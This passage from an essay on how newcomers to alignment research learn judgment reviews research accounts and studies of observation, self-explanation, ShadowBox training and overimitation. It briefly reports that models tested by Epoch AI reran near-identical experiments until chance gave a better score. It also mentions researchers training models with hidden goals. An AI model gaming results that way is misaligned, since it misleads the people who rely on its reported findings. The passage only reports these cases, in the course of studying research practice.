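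Two months later, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) concluded that the team's work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". Conjecture had also run Refine, a programme to help five people develop new approaches to alignment, but judged that it had not produced radically different ones. *What I learned running Refine* announced that Conjecture would not run another group in the foreseeable future, partly because Shimi considered the work on methods more fundamental.

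### Where the accounts agree and conflict

| Question | Agreement | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How to test an idea | Get cheap feedback early | Christiano invents failures, Perez runs experiments and Olah asks a mentor |
| When to drop an idea | Compare it with alternatives | Christiano looks for one plausible failure, while Perez waits for a more promising project |
| Whom to listen to | Talk to experienced researchers | Gorbunov tells students to ignore them |
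| Where to start | Know why the problem matters | Demski starts from the whole problem, while Perez often starts from a promising result |

Much of this conflict comes from differences in the work. Christiano studies AI systems that do not exist yet, so he cannot simply test them, whereas many of Perez's experiments take only hours. Perez recommends more thinking and fewer experiments for conceptual questions. For example, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week considering which kinds of misbehaviour would be worth demonstrating before training models with hidden goals. A newcomer can therefore choose between these methods partly by how quickly an experiment could settle the question.

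The accounts also differ in how much they tell a learner about actual decisions:

| Account | Real cases | Cues | Rejected options | When to change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My research methodology* | Christiano's own proposals | A failure story that contradicts nothing he knows | Yes, with reasons | After a plausible failure |
| Christiano and colleagues | An invented vault | Criteria for a valid counterexample | Yes, with reasons | When the Breaker wins |
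| Nanda | Mostly links to earlier work | Excitement, boredom, unease | No | When learning stops |
| *Research Taste Exercises* | No | Wanting to read the finished paper | No | At a review every year or two |
| Perez | Two changes of direction | Slow or expensive experiments | Yes | When another project looks better |
| Interviews with Nanda, Langosco and others | None from the interviews | No | No | No |
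| Shimi | Historical examples | Activities that take too much effort | No | When a habit does not suit the problem |

These essays and interviews are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Nanda was one of the three people in the structured interviews on research skill, and the interviewer recommends Olah's exercises. Demski builds on Christiano's method and was one of the researchers Shimi interviewed.

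### Survivorship and hindsight

The survivorship bias that Olah mentions can mislead readers. Suppose 100 students follow their mentors' advice and ten of them do important work, while another 100 ignore it and five do. Those five can honestly say that ignoring their mentors worked. Nobody asks the 95 who did the same and failed, so readers cannot see that following the advice worked twice as often.

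Success can also depend on timing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda attributed his success to "mostly luck". He joined his field when it was tiny and growing quickly, so he could soon become one of its most experienced people. Perez recalls that around the release of GPT-3 there were many easy discoveries to make with language models, which favoured trying things quickly. Someone with the same habits might do less well in a more crowded field.

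Hindsight also affects these accounts. Perez says that generating questions with a model now sounds obvious, and Christiano says the same about the flaws in iterated amplification. Both noticed the effect, but noticing it does not recover the doubts or options they had at the time.

Accounts of failure help to correct both problems, especially if people write them soon afterwards. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, three newcomers mentored by Wentworth describe their first three weeks. They planned to find a general method for precisely defining intuitive concepts such as roundness, hoping it would also work for concepts such as agency. After some reading and a conversation with Turner, they decided it was a bad project and started again. Conjecture, in its review, admits that most of its work had not made meaningful progress. The company's impression was that one team learned more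 in two months of quick experiments than in the previous six months of long projects.

Even a flawed account can contain advice that people can test. One reader condensed research principles, mainly from Nanda's sequence, into instructions for an AI coding agent. The agent then completed a variation on a published experiment that it had not managed with simpler instructions. The reader had kept revising the instructions until the agent succeeded and did not test which ones mattered, so the principles may have contributed little to the result.

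*11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists questions that the researcher Dane Sherburn uses to compare projects, including whether any possible result would change Sherburn's mind. One of the design experts in Schraagen's cola study asked much the same question while working, so Sherburn's advice has some support from what experts do in practice. A newcomer can apply the question to a project before running any experiments.

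## What learners gain from watching and predicting an expert

A newcomer who has watched a strong researcher's recordings may feel ready to make similar decisions. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) tested whether people can trust this feeling. They first surveyed 500 people about learning new skills, and 72% thought watching others was the most effective kind of help. In their experiments, repeated watching made people more confident but no better at the task.

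### Confidence after repeated watching

In three of the experiments, people watched a few-second clip of a task either once or 20 times, without practicing it. In the maze and moonwalk experiments, everyone then predicted their score and made one attempt. In the darts experiment, some people predicted their score and others made one attempt.

| Task | People | Predicted score: 1 viewing | Predicted score: 20 viewings | Actual score: 1 viewing | Actual score: 20 viewings |
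|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (0 to 100 points) | 193 | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Doing the moonwalk (strangers' ratings, 1 to 10) | 100 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (0 to 100%) | 270 | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Repeated watching raised the predictions in all three tasks, while the differences in actual scores were small enough to be due to chance.

In another experiment, 1,003 people rated, from 1 to 7, their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under some dishes. Those who watched a video of the trick 20 times gave an average rating of 3.9, compared with 3.1 for those who saw it once. Reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds made no clear difference. When Kardas and O'Brien cropped the video to hide the performer's movements, repeated watching no longer significantly affected how much people thought they had learned. Viewers'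 confidence seems to have come from following what the performer did.

The last experiment tested ways to reduce the illusion. Visitors to a Chicago museum rated how much they had learned after 20 viewings of a clip of someone juggling bowling pins. For the next minute, some held the pins without juggling them, some wrote a detailed explanation of what the juggler did, and some read the pins' weight and dimensions. The average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7 among those who held the pins and hardly changed in the other two groups.

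These skills were mostly physical and the clips contained no spoken reasoning, so a two-hour research recording should teach more. Kardas and O'Brien also measured only a first attempt, and people who had watched many times might have improved faster once they started practising. But viewers of research recordings are even less likely to notice their overconfidence, because researchers seldom get feedback as quickly as dart throwers do. The nearest equivalent of holding the pins would be opening the researcher's code and trying to produce the next plot.

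### Explaining each step to oneself

Viewers can also study a recording more actively. The psychologist Michelene Chi investigated why some students learn much more than others from worked examples, which are textbook problems with the solution written out. Like research recordings, worked examples show each step but often omit the reason for it. In one example, about a block hanging from three strings, students had to treat the knot joining the strings as "the body", with no explanation of why. The reason is that all three forces meet at the knot and must cancel out, since the knot does not move.

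In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight students learn mechanics from a textbook over several weeks. The students thought aloud while studying three worked examples, then solved 19 problems without feedback. The researchers afterwards compared the four best solvers, who averaged 82%, with the other four, who averaged 46%.

The better solvers made about 16 comments on the physics of each example, and the weaker solvers made about four. Nearly all the better solvers' comments explained a step, for example by saying what it was for or when it works. One student said it was wise to line up the axes with a slope because then only one force would need splitting into parts. About a third of the weaker solvers' comments only described the diagram.

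The two groups could state Newton's laws equally well before they saw the examples. They also talked about the same amount while solving problems, so the better solvers were not simply more talkative. However, eight students is a very small sample, and greater ability may lead students to explain more.

Experiments that prompt only some learners to explain are better evidence. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of 69 comparisons with 5,917 learners, which Bisra and four colleagues first published in 2018. Prompting had an average effect of g = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65), so the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of unprompted learners. The effect was 0.36 for worked examples. Bisra also cites a 2017 meta-analysis of mathematics learning by Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, which found a small to moderate effect.

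Part of the benefit may come from spending longer on the material. The average effect was 0.72 in studies where prompted learners took more time. In the five studies where both groups took equally long, prompted learners still did clearly better, with an average effect of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.65). The difference between the two averages could be due to chance. In the same amount of time, a learner would therefore probably gain more from explaining one recording thoroughly than from watching two.

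In six studies in Bisra's meta-analysis, learners who produced explanations did better than learners who received them (g = 0.35). In an experiment that Bisra reviews, Cho and Jonassen (2012) found producing and receiving explanations equally effective, but learners did better still when they compared their own explanation with the one supplied. These findings support writing down a reason before hearing the expert's. Learners predicted the next step and explained their prediction in only one study in the meta-analysis. The effect was 1.37, but the study had just 62 participants, and Bisra discounts the result because something peculiar to that study could have caused it.

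Writing an explanation did not make the museum visitors less confident. This does not conflict with Bisra's meta-analysis, which measured what people had learned, because Kardas and O'Brien measured what people thought they had learned. Someone studying a recording should probably explain the steps in order to learn, then try some of the work to find out how much they have learned.

### Watching with a partner

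In *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively*, Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008) compared five ways of learning to solve physics problems. Students had a tutor, watched, in pairs or alone, a video of another student being tutored, worked with a partner without a video, or studied alone. The pairs who watched the video also worked on the same problems as the student in it, and they learned as much as the tutored students.

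A later experiment tested whether including a student in the video matters. *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017) describes how Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014) recorded five tutors teaching ten students about diffusion, the process that spreads dye through water. The same tutors then recorded lectures on the same material. Forty other students watched in pairs, half seeing a tutoring session and half a lecture. Every pair could pause the video and had to agree on written answers to seven problems.

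On 11 test questions about unfamiliar situations, students who had watched tutoring improved significantly, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the tutored students. Students who had watched a lecture did not improve significantly. The comparison between the two types of video is less certain than it looks because the statistical test treated all 40 viewers as independent, even though they had discussed their answers with partners.

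Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian concluded that the tutoring videos led viewers to discuss the material more and contribute more ideas of their own. If the same is true of research, a recording of a senior researcher helping a newcomer may teach more than one of the researcher explaining their work to the camera. The newcomer would ask some of the viewers' questions and make some of their mistakes. But the tutoring videos were about diffusion, which has a settled explanation that the tutor can give. Two viewers discussing an open research question could convince each other of a wrong answer, and the video might not include anything that corrects them.

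### ShadowBox training

Benjamin Bloom and his colleague Broder used think-aloud transcripts for teaching as early as 1950. They recorded students answering difficult multiple-choice questions. When they did not know an answer, weaker students skipped the question or guessed, while stronger students first ruled out the options that seemed wrong. The weaker students' scores rose after Bloom and Broder gave them transcripts of the stronger students and let them find the differences themselves.

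*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) cites this work as a forerunner of the ShadowBox method. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the first version of ShadowBox to prepare firefighters for rare emergencies such as earthquakes. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank three to six options and write down their reasons. The options may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to look for. Trainees then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts saw that they had missed. If the experts disagree, the trainees see the minority view too.

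Hintze tested the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who all worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the average score for agreement with the experts was 86.9 among the 14 officers who had seen the experts' answers and 73.6 among the 15 who had not. Hintze did not adjust for how well the groups had done at the start.

Gary Klein, who helped develop the critical decision method, and Joseph Borders then tested whether the training would work without an instructor to lead discussion. Their scenarios taught military personnel to deal with civilians without antagonising them. In the first evaluation, 29 Marines saw the experts' answers after each decision and 31 did not. In the group that saw the answers, agreement with the experts' first choice rose from 46% in the first scenario to 59% in the fourth. The other group started at a similar level and ended at 44%.

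Klein and Borders call this a 28% improvement because 13 percentage points is 28% of the starting figure. Each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the gain is about one extra match with the experts for every two trainees. Eight of the 29 Marines agreed with the experts less at the end than at the beginning.

In the second evaluation, 30 new army officers did the same scenarios on tablets. Their agreement rose from 48% to 58% in an average of 47 minutes. There was no comparison group, and everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the last one may simply have been easier. Klein and Borders think this unlikely, because the Marines had scored similarly on the first and last scenarios.

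All these scores measure agreement with experts, and the choice of experts made a large difference. Klein and Borders began with eight but dropped five whose answers did not fit the approach they wanted to teach, which was to build civilians' trust. The Marines' score therefore measured agreement with three people who already favoured that approach. It may be the best approach, but Klein and Borders did not observe how the trainees later treated civilians. They also scored only the trainees' first choices, not their reasons. Borders worked at the time for ShadowBox Training, a company that now sells courses based on the method, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

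Klein and Borders observed that child protection caseworkers tried to follow the official guidelines when asked which action to take. Highly skilled caseworkers differed much more from the rest when asked which cues to monitor. Someone adapting the method for research should therefore ask "What in this plot worries you?" as well as "What would you run next?"

### Predicting the next step in a recorded session

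A learner can combine these methods to study a recorded research session. This builds on the approach of some viewers of Nanda's 2022 recording, who paused it to guess what came next.

1. Pause just before a decision. Someone who has already seen the recording should choose the times, since a learner who chooses them will often stop after hearing a hint. They should include some moments when the researcher simply continued, so that a pause does not give away a change of plan.
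2. Write down the next step and the reason for it. The question can be as general as "What would you do now, and why?" In Bisra's own experiment, with 126 people reading short texts, general prompts led to better short answers than prompts about specific content.
3. Resume the recording and watch until the researcher has acted and, if possible, given a reason.
4. Compare the steps and the reasons separately. The learner should decide beforehand how similar two steps must be to count as a match, or they will be tempted to count near misses.
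5. Record the cue that the researcher used and the learner missed.

Suppose the researcher in the invented lie detector example had recorded their day. The learner pauses the video when the 97% score appears and writes, "Test it on 500 more prompts to make sure the result holds." When the video resumes, the researcher says that the result feels too clean and drops the project. The learner rewinds to the morning, when the prompt file was on the screen, and sees that most of the lying prompts run onto a second line. They might write, "I missed that the lying prompts were longer. I should look at the data before collecting more."

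The researcher never mentioned length, so the learner is only guessing that it was the cue. The learner should mark this as a guess and check whether the researcher reacts to similar differences in other recordings.

### What 12 matches out of 20 can show

Suppose a learner pauses a recording 20 times and correctly predicts the researcher's next step at 12 of the pauses, or 60%. Someone who wrote "run the simplest check" at every pause, without watching the video, would have been right at nine, or 45%. The learner's achievement is therefore the three additional correct predictions.

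With so few pauses, even the 60% is very uncertain. Its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) ≈ 0.11

so an approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.11, or from 39% to 81%. The fixed guess's 45% lies well inside this range.

Because the learner and the fixed guess faced the same pauses, a comparison pause by pause is more informative. The results might look like this:

| | Fixed guess matches | Fixed guess misses |
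|---|---|---|
| Learner matches | 6 | 6 |
| Learner misses | 3 | 5 |

At 11 pauses both matched or both missed, so those pauses don't show which is better. Of the other nine, the learner alone matched at six and the fixed guess alone matched at three. If the learner were no better than the fixed guess, each of the nine would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least six favouring the learner would be 130/512, or about 25%. The most favourable case for the learner would be matching at all nine pauses where the fixed guess did, plus three more. Even then, the chance of all three differences favouring the learner by luck would be 1 in 8.

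If the learner kept winning and losing at the rates in the table, they would need about 155 pauses, or nearly eight recordings of this length, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead. The number should be higher if the pauses come from only a few sessions, because decisions within a project depend on each other. A learner who works out early that the researcher distrusts the data will get several later predictions right because of that one insight. The small number of pauses and the dependence between decisions also make a rise from nine matches in one recording to 12 in the next poor evidence of improvement.

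Even a reliable lead would show only that the learner can predict this researcher. Suppose the researcher made a mistake at five of the 20 pauses. One learner matches the researcher at 12 pauses, including all five mistakes, and makes poor suggestions at the other eight, so only seven of this learner's decisions are good. Another matches at only ten, none of them mistakes, and proposes something better at all five pauses where the researcher made a mistake. The second learner makes at least 15 good decisions but gets a lower score. In Nanda's recording, a viewer who proposed correcting the suspected error in the learning rate code would have been marked wrong if Nanda had tried something else.

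A group could reduce this problem by asking two or three other senior researchers to make predictions at the same pauses. If they match the recorded researcher at only 13 of the 20, the learner's 12 is about as good as anyone should expect. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about proposals, so even senior researchers may do poorly at predicting each other's decisions about what to work on. Where they disagree with the recorded researcher, the learner will probably learn more from their reasons than from the score.

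The notes on missed cues are useful even after a single session, when the score is still a poor measure of skill. A learner who failed to look at the raw data in six of their eight misses knows what to practise.

### What a mentor adds

A learner cannot ask questions of a researcher in a recording. In the lie detector example, the learner might want to ask whether the researcher would have kept the project if matching the prompt lengths had taken an hour instead of two days. A mentor could answer immediately, and the learner would find out how much the decision depended on the time required.

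A recording also gives learners no feedback on their own proposals. If a learner suggests training a model on prompt length alone but the researcher drops the project, the video doesn't show what the learner's test would have found. Klein and Borders acknowledge the same weakness in ShadowBox, where the scenario continues the same way whatever the trainee chooses. A mentor could tell the learner that the suggestion was better than what the researcher did, or that it was sensible but the reason for it was wrong.

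Learners may be able to replace some of what a tutor provides by asking themselves questions at each pause. In a 2001 experiment that Chi and colleagues describe, tutors could only ask general questions, such as "What were you thinking there?", and could not explain anything or give feedback. Their students learned as much as students with ordinary tutoring. But those students were learning established science, where they could check their ideas against what was already known. A newcomer with a plausible but mistaken research plan may explain it to themselves thoroughly and still see nothing wrong with it.

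Learners also need comments on their own projects, where nobody has marked the points at which to stop and decide. The researcher with the 97% score had to notice that there was a decision to make, while a newcomer might have gone straight to writing up the result. A mentor who reads the newcomer's logs can point out where they should have stopped to think.

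## Copying a researcher's methods without the reasons

A learner who predicts an expert's decisions correctly may have learned only the expert's habits. A researcher's favourite tools, vocabulary, confidence and contempt for certain problems are easy to notice and copy, but it is harder to see when these habits work.

In the invented lie detector example, a newcomer might hear the researcher say that the 97% score "felt too clean" and start saying the same about every high score. Later the newcomer trains a detector on prompts of equal length, gets 97% again and drops the detector. The researcher would have kept it, because prompt length could not explain the score this time.

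### Children, chimpanzees and useless steps

Overimitation means copying all of someone's actions, including those that don't help reach the goal. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first removed a bolt on top of the box and pushed a stick into the hole behind it, where the stick only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward.

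Half the chimpanzees and half the children started with an opaque box and then moved to a clear one, in which they could see that the top hole led nowhere. The others used the boxes in the reverse order. Horner and Whiten counted how often each of them put the stick into the useless top hole, as a share of all insertions:

| Median share of useless insertions | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
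| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see what it did, and mostly stopped when they could. The children kept copying it even when they could see what it did. Children in a pilot study had said that the game was about copying, so the experimenter left the room while each child tried the task, to reduce any pressure to please her. There were only six chimpanzees in each order, but the difference from the children is large.

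Much of research is like the opaque box, because a newcomer cannot see which of a strong researcher's habits produce the results. Copying everything is reasonable at that point, but it is a mistake to keep copying a step after seeing that it does nothing.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They first trained 63 children aged three to five on familiar containers. For example, the experimenter would tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, then praise the child for saying that the feather was unnecessary. He then opened unfamiliar but largely transparent puzzle objects, again adding a useless step, and left the child to try. The children often copied the step. Children who had not watched him rarely did it, so the objects were not too difficult to understand.

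The children who had been best at spotting useless steps during training copied just as often as the rest. They could criticise the feather on a familiar jar, but did not do the same with a new object. In a second experiment, 29 children were warned that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra" and told to leave it out, but they copied about as often as children who had not been warned. The first group also kept copying after the experimenter told them that the study was over and asked them to check that the toys were back inside. Copying fell clearly on one of the three objects, but was still about four times as common as among children who had not watched. Copying came closest to stopping with an object in two halves, where the useless action was on the half without the toy. When nothing connected the halves, there was no clear difference between children who had watched the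 useless step and children who had not.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children who watch an adult act on purpose come to believe that every action is necessary. Other evidence supports a social explanation. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, found that children who copied an unnecessary action rated it as less rational than did children who left it out. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a view that children treat the action as a rule everyone ought to follow. Newcomers to research could copy a habit for either reason. Those who believe it is necessary would need to see what happens without it, and those who copy to fit in would need to be told that they may drop it.

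Adults overimitate too. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a similar clear box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it, using the useless steps, while a real visitor stood nearby. Of 100 people who saw this, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps themselves, compared with 18 of 121 who had not seen it. Adults copied about as much as children. The visitors didn't know they were in an experiment and thought the researcher was another visitor, so the effect did not depend on seeing her as an expert.

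Opening a box is much simpler than doing research, so these experiments cannot show how often new researchers overimitate. They suggest, though, that advice not to copy blindly may have little effect. A learner could instead attempt a problem before watching the expert, like the children who opened the puzzle objects without a demonstration, and then question any step they added only after watching. If the step is easy to test, the learner can leave it out and see whether the result changes.

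### A wheel that got faster

Copying with little understanding can produce very good results. A team in Lille asked 70 students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and learned the wheel's speed after every one. The next student saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

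On the final attempt, the wheels of the first person in each chain averaged about 124 metres an hour, and those of the fifth averaged about 146. The highest possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first person's average and the maximum. The students' understanding did not improve along the chains, as measured by a test after their attempts in which they predicted the faster wheel in each of ten pairs. The first people averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.5.

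In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written explanation, but the wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without one. Weights close to the axle make the wheel faster because it is easier to spin, and extra weight towards the top and right makes it faster by giving it a better start. Only six of the 56 people who inherited an explanation received one that covered both principles. Those who learned about one principle mostly built wheels that fitted it, and understood the other less well than people who had inherited no explanation. Giving learners a reason is therefore not always better than giving them a habit, because an incomplete reason can stop them from looking further.

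Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and questioned the original finding that understanding did not improve. The wheels again got faster, and scores on the ten pairs again had no clear relationship with speed. But the written explanations improved over the first four people in each chain, and people with faster wheels tended to write better ones. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test measured the wrong skill, since people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. Their own measure, the written explanations, also has a weakness, because everyone after the first person had read an earlier explanation and some of the improvement could come from repeating it.

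The students also had some useful intuitions from the start. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher outside the team, pointed out that they had avoided arrangements that were worse in every respect. "Learners do not tinker at random", he said. An earlier paper by two members of the Lille team is compatible with this. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) found that reasoning plays an important role in producing innovations, although groups can make more complex things than any one person can in the same time. The wheel experiments therefore support copying only when the learner partly understands what is being copied.

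### Whether research gives the same feedback

According to a review of such experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, people can improve their results without accurate understanding as long as they copy successful solutions selectively. They therefore have to know which solutions succeeded. In Lille, they could see this from a timer almost at once. Speed was the only goal, the track never changed, and a bad wheel used up one attempt.

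Some research tasks come close to this. A researcher who wants a higher score on a fixed benchmark can copy someone's training settings without knowing why they work, and keep them if the score rises by more than the noise. But choosing by score can still go wrong. The models that Epoch AI tested kept rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score.

Choosing a research problem meets none of the conditions. Results may take months, every project is different, and experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better. A chain in Lille made 25 attempts, which would take a researcher who tests three ideas a year more than eight years.

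Twenty-five attempts would also be far too few. Suppose a habit raises the share of projects that succeed from 30% to 40%, a very valuable improvement. A researcher would need to compare about 356 projects that used the habit with 356 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At three projects a year, this would take one researcher about 237 years.

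A field with 200 such researchers would finish that many projects in a little over a year. The field could therefore discover that a habit works even if no member could find out alone. But it would have to record who used the habit and count the failures, though researchers seldom publish them. Without those records, a habit may spread because a famous researcher has it.

### A newcomer's idea of "real" research

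In *Part 2*, one of a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, a newcomer to an alignment research programme describes picking up a harmful view of research from the forum. One influence was a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, about having worked things out from "the null string", meaning from no input. Another was the complaint that most safety researchers avoid the hard problems and choose projects that guarantee a paper. The newcomer also came to believe that alignment, unlike ordinary science, cannot rely on experiments and gradual improvement.

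The newcomer took all this to mean that a serious person should sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence. Each idea discouraged something useful. The newcomer was less inclined to read earlier work because they thought they should start from nothing, and contempt for safe papers put them off projects with a clear scope. Doubts about gradual improvement discouraged experiments, and the belief that the hard part must come first discouraged work on simpler versions of the problem. The newcomer ended up doing either nothing or work only loosely related to preventing a disaster.

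The newcomer changed their mind after seeing alignment researchers build on earlier results, run experiments and make modest improvements. The newcomer came to think that the field had plenty of good project ideas and that people to carry them out were scarcer.

The newcomer presents these views as personal misreadings of the forum's writers. One commenter replied that people can develop their own arguments and still read everyone else's. The commenter also defended the complaint about papers, on the grounds that academic publication standards had not matched what was useful for alignment. The doubt about experiments is strongest where a failure would be catastrophic and nobody could learn from it in time, but the newcomer had adopted the contempt for ordinary research without that condition.

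This is one person's recollection, and the harm might have had other causes, such as not having a mentor. The newcomer's later opinions may well be better, but they matched the practice of the people in the new programme, so they could also have been borrowed.

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah warns that a researcher's taste is probably "very influenced by your research cluster", meaning their advisers and collaborators. He suggests that researchers find a neighbouring school with different taste, state the strongest version of its view, and explain where they agree or disagree. A newcomer who can only describe the other school as foolish has probably copied their group's contempt without learning the reasons for it.

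Nanda similarly warns that even great papers contain makeshift choices and flaws, though new researchers often assume that everything in a paper was reasonable or had a principled justification. For example, a team might have trained five copies of a model because it lacked the resources for six, and a newcomer might then treat five as the correct number. Nanda advises readers to ask why the authors made each choice and what else they could have done. He also says taste often carries over poorly from other fields, so a habit that worked well in physics may need checking too.

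### Borrowing judgment at first

Beginners cannot check every habit before they use it. Nanda tells them that relying heavily on mentors and established research directions is normal early on, and that trying to force good judgment too soon can be counterproductive. Olah generally favours thinking hard about one's interests and then moving to a group that shares them, but he also accepts temporarily adopting the current group's interests and exercising good taste within them.

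Demanding reasons too early can also stop people from starting. In another of the short posts, the newcomer describes someone who plans to replace some dim lamps. A friend explains colour temperature, colour rendering, shades and the right light for each time of day, and the person buys no lamps. A mentor who made a student justify every inherited habit might likewise keep the student from starting.

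Whiten and colleagues give a more general defence of copying, which they call "copy-all, refine later". Someone who copies everything learns the useful steps immediately and can drop the useless ones with experience. This is good advice for a beginner, as long as they do later drop the useless steps. The zoo study did not test whether people do so, because the researchers stepped in as soon as a visitor had opened the box. In research, feedback is slow, so it is easy to keep a useless habit for years.

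Learners are more likely to refine borrowed rules if they keep a list of them, noting who each came from and when to review it. Nanda's method of learning from mentors also helps. He suggests that learners predict a mentor's answer and reasoning before asking a question, then repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask what they missed. The mentor will notice if a learner has copied only the conclusion, because the learner will struggle to explain the argument.

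### Four tests for reasons

Cho and colleagues used hundreds of examples to check for copied style. A learner with only one mentor or essay to learn from can instead apply the following tests to a rule such as "distrust a score that looks too clean".

1. Change one fact of the case and ask whether the decision should change. Making the prompts equally long should change it, but seeing the score in the evening instead of the afternoon should not. Someone who has learned only the phrase will drop the detector every time.
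2. Ask when the rule fails. A program that distinguishes English from French should be right almost every time, so a score of 99% is no reason for suspicion. The rule needs an expected score to compare with.
3. Try a case from another area. Suppose a program identifies pneumonia from X-rays with 97% accuracy, but most of the sick patients came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another. A learner who understood the lie detector case would ask whether the program had learned to recognise the hospital.
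4. Compare experts who disagree. Nanda recoils from messy results. Michael Nielsen, whom Olah quotes, says that people naturally shy away from a messy field, but that the mess is an opportunity because simplifying ideas may be waiting there. Copying either man's attitude to mess would be a mistake. Nanda is describing reactions to experimental results, where mess may come from a bug, and Nielsen is describing whole fields, where it may mean that nobody has found the right concept.

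A learner who answers these questions alone has to use the judgment they are trying to acquire. An expert can help, but may invent plausible limits for a rule if asked for them directly, as Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests. The learner would do better to present the altered case as a new problem, without mentioning the rule, and see what the expert decides. Sometimes the expert will decide well but be unable to say why. The learner can still use the rule then, but should treat its limits as unknown.

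### The tests applied to one heuristic

Olah's essay *Research Taste Exercises* includes a question from Rachel Prudden: would you be excited to read your planned paper if another group had published it? Olah calls this a pretty good heuristic but doesn't explain in the essay why it works or when it fails.

Prudden's question helps a student judge the value of a result, but not the work needed to get it or the chance of success. If the idea came from a rival instead of the student, that should not affect whether the project is worth doing, and it does not affect the answer to the question, because the student is already imagining someone else's paper. This is probably the question's main benefit, since people tend to overvalue their own ideas. But if the project would take two years instead of two weeks, the imagined paper would be just as exciting, and the student might still sensibly decide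 against it.

The heuristic fails when the reader's excitement is a poor guide. Before joining the programme, the newcomer who wrote *Part 2* would probably have been excited only by a brilliant new way to align a superintelligence. The newcomer later admired safety research that combined a dozen "obvious" ideas in a careful experiment, but might have rejected that kind of project if asked Prudden's question a month earlier.

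A useful result can be dull to read about. In medicine, for example, few doctors would be excited to read a second drug trial that found the same effect as the first, but it might convince them to prescribe the drug.

Two other contributors to Olah's essay disagree with Prudden, at least in part. Boaz Barak prefers projects that isolate the main obstacle, and these may fail Prudden's test because their value lies in the later work they make possible. Christian Szegedy recalls that other people at first called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. If they were typical readers, his imagined papers would have failed the test with almost everyone except him.

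Given Barak's objection and the drug trial, a better question is "If another group had published this, what would anyone do differently?" It keeps the benefit of imagining someone else as the author and depends less on excitement. The student still has to estimate separately the resources the project would need and its chance of success. Szegedy's objection is harder to answer, because readers may not see what they could do with an unfamiliar idea, and neither question helps the student distinguish a good idea that everyone dismisses from a bad one. A student whose idea is dismissed could look for a small experiment whose result would surprise the people who dismissed it.
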